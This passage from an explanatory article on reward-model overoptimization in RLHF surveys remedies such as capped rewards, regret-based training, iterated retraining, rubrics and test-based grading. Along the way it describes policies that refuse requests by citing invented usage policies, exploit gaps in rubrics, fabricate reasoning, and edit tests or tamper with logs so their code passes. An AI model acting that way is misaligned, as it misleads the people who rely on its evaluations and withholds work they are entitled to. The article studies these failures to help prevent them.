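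The cap can be set too high or too low. At 0.60, C still outscores the other answers by enough to appear 45% of the time, and quality is only 0.67. At 0.36, all three answers tie and the policy learns nothing. To find a good cap, people have to check high-scoring answers and note where quality stops rising with the score.

A smoother option is to subtract the score of a reference answer and pass the result through the sigmoid function. The first point above the reference then adds 0.23 to the reward, while going from 5 points above to 6 adds 0.004. This works poorly with GRPO. If four answers score 5, 5, 5 and 6 points above the reference, the sigmoid shrinks the difference between them, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the shrinkage. A hard cap at 5 would make the four scores equal and remove the incentive to reach 6.

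Developers can also limit the gaps between scores while training the reward model. Hong and colleagues tried a *hinge loss*, which stops widening the gap between two answers' scores once it reaches a set size. It sometimes beat the Bradley-Terry loss on answers from unfamiliar models. A loss designed to push the scores further apart was consistently less accurate.

### Hedging against a wrong score

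The minimum and the variance penalty are pessimistic, since they assume the worst when the reward models disagree. Too much pessimism wastes good information. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from May 2026, proposes a milder rule based on *regret*, the gap between a policy's reward and that of the best policy under the true rewards.

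Suppose a reward model scores three answers 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the true rewards may differ from these by a total of 0.5 points. A policy that trusts the scores always writes the first answer. If the second is really worth 1.3, its regret is 0.3. The table compares it with two more cautious policies:

| Aim | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
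| Highest expected score | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Best worst-case reward | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.35 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.21 |

The worst case for absolute reward is that the policy's most common answer is overrated. The absolute-reward rule therefore splits evenly between the first two answers, so that neither is the most common, even though one scored higher. If the first is really worth 1.5, the even split has a regret of 0.35, which is more than the maximum regret from simply trusting the scores. The regret rule also hedges, but it still picks the higher-scoring answer more often.

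A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the practical version works with samples. It adds a bonus in GRPO-style training for answers that score well but that the policy seldom writes. In the paper's experiments, the gold reward peaked at 1.43 with this method, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for optimizing the worst-case reward. Pessimism can therefore hurt performance, since optimizing the worst-case reward did worse than GRPO and PPO, which lack this kind of protection.

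Hedging only spreads probability among answers that score well. In the example with the authoritative tone, poor answer C has the highest score. With the same allowance of 0.5 points, the regret rule on its own would give C 59% of the probability and good answer A 39%. That is better than always writing C, but a correct ranking would help much more.

### Retraining on the new policy's answers

Reward models are weakest on answers unlike those in their training data, and optimization produces such answers. The obvious response is to stop optimizing, have people compare the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model with those comparisons, and optimize again. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022 because their reward models lacked data on high-scoring answers.

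Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied the procedure in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, used in place of raters, compared responses to 1,000 prompts. They varied what carried over from earlier rounds.

Carrying over the comparisons from earlier rounds helped most. Reward models trained on data from all rounds gave clearly better policies than those trained only on the latest round. Mixing old and new comparisons while keeping the total fixed did only slightly better than using the latest round, so most of the benefit of pooling seems to come from having more data. Pooling also keeps examples of failures that the policy no longer produces.

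Carrying over old reward models helped less than pooling the data. Averaging their scores or their parameters worked about as well as using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter reward models instead of 70-million-parameter ones, averaging the scores worked much better and nearly matched pooling the data by the fourth round.

Returning to the supervised model at the start of each round was the safest choice, although it discards the previous round's progress along with its damage. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had overoptimized early rarely recovered. By then its outputs had lost much of their variety, which left little for the better reward model to filter, and the average gold reward stayed below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a point between the previous policy's initial and final parameters worked better, but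 the worst runs still didn't recover.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth round with every method. The first round's policy collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, while policies from later rounds still had positive gold rewards in that range.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. The gold model applied the same standard in every round, but human raters can get tired or be misled. Raters who prefer confident falsehoods in the first round will probably still prefer them in the fourth, and by then the policy may be better at producing them. Fresh comparisons correct a reward model's predictions of what its raters prefer, so they work best when the raters are reliable. They are also the most expensive remedy, because people have to label new answers every round.

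### Simulated judges and human judges

Most of these gains come from experiments in which a model decided whether the policy had improved.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Who judged the policy's answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | One model's chance errors | Gold reward model | Several reward models to train and run |
| Ensemble with varied pretraining | Some errors inherited from pretraining | Larger reward model, PaLM 2 | Pretraining each model |
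| Non-negative factors | Reliance on length and style | Benchmarks, GPT-4.1, two experts | A more complicated reward model |
| Penalty on the batch average | Stretched hidden states | Gold reward model, AlpacaEval | Lower accuracy on easy pairs |
| Sycophancy probe | Flattery | GPT-4 | Labeled examples of sycophancy |
| Regret-based training | Too much trust in the top score | Gold reward | Choosing how much error to allow for |
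| Repeated rounds | Answers unlike the training data | Gold reward model | New comparisons in every round |

The gains from ensembles with shared pretraining, regret-based training and repeated rounds all come from experiments with a simulated gold reward. These experiments leave out raters' mistakes, because the gold model's choices are correct by definition. Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but left several kinds in place. Their result is the better guide to practice because they trained their reward models on real human comparisons.

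A convincing test would train one policy with the ordinary reward model and another with the improved one, then have people compare the two. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest a first step that needs no policy training. A developer samples answers from the starting policy, has people rate them, and weights each answer by exp(score/λ), where the score comes from the reward model. The weighted average rating minus the plain average estimates how much the ideal policy would gain from that reward model. The developer can reuse the same ratings for every candidate reward model. The estimate becomes unreliable when λ is small, because a few high-scoring answers then carry nearly all the weight.

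### Reasoning judges and rubrics

Some developers have replaced the reward model that outputs only a score with a language model that writes out its reasoning before grading a response. It can use that reasoning to check a calculation or find a contradiction, whereas a scalar head has to do this in a single forward pass. Writing text for every rollout also takes more compute.

A policy can also fool a reasoning judge, as one did by refusing requests and citing usage policies it had invented. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues explain that a policy trained on an AI judge's verdicts inherits the judge's blind spots and can learn to produce what the judge favors. Human raters often still influence the verdicts, since the judge may itself have gone through preference training.

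A rubric gives the judge a written list of requirements. A rubric for the beach post might award two points for mentioning the first date, one for the nerves, one for the request for advice and two for inventing nothing. Developers can read, debate and fix a rubric, which they can't do with billions of parameters.

Rubrics can also catch answers that are unacceptable even though they win a comparison. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe an answer that opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful instructions anyway. It might beat an answer that gives the instructions straight away, but a rubric can fail both.

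A policy can exploit whatever a rubric leaves out. "First date, nervous, beach, any tips?" would earn all six points despite being a poor summary. Requiring full sentences fixes that case, but the policy then exploits another gap. Wang and colleagues list selective compliance and hidden errors among the ways policies exploit rubric-based graders. A rubric for medical advice or fiction would need many more items than one for a 48-token summary, and someone would still have to decide how to weight them.

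### Tests and proofs

Flattery doesn't work on a program that checks the answer, but the program evaluates less of the task than a person would. In a multiple-choice test with four options, a policy that guesses earns a quarter of the reward on average, and each lucky guess reinforces any false reasoning that came before it. Wang and colleagues call this a split between process and outcome, and warn that it can teach models to fabricate their reasoning.

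Coding agents can also tamper with the check. They may edit the tests, as the models trained by Redwood Research learned to do, or interfere with the logs that record the result. Developers can prevent test edits by keeping the tests where the agent can't change them. Hidden tests make it harder to write code that handles only the known cases, but a program can pass every hidden test and still fail on a case they don't cover.

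Formal proofs come closest to closing these gaps, because a proof checker verifies every step as well as the conclusion. But if someone mistranslates the theorem into the formal language, a policy can still earn full reward for proving something easier than intended. Also, few of the things people ask chatbots for can be stated as theorems.

### What recent recipes use

Most recipes published in 2025 and 2026 match the grader to the task. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Mellum 2 used automatic checks, Beam used a language model as a judge, and Rufus-Air used a preference-trained reward model for general chat.

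Other developers combine several reward signals, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. How well this prevents exploitation depends on the weight given to each signal. If a policy can gain more reward by exploiting the weakest signal than by improving its answers, it will tend to do that.

Preference-trained scores are still used where there is no answer to check, as in conversation, creative writing, tone and summaries like the one of the beach post. They also help choose training data, as in the filtering of Skywork's 40 million comparisons. None of these recipes is reported to rely on a large ensemble or a regret-based objective. Their protection comes mostly from simpler measures, such as checking outputs with a program where possible, penalizing length, choosing prompts the reward model handles well and stopping early.

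Wang and colleagues warn that when developers keep improving a grader against the policy it trains, the two can adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots. The grader could then give high scores to everything the policy does, and both would seem to be improving. Developers should therefore keep at least one judge out of training entirely, preferably a group of people with time to check facts.
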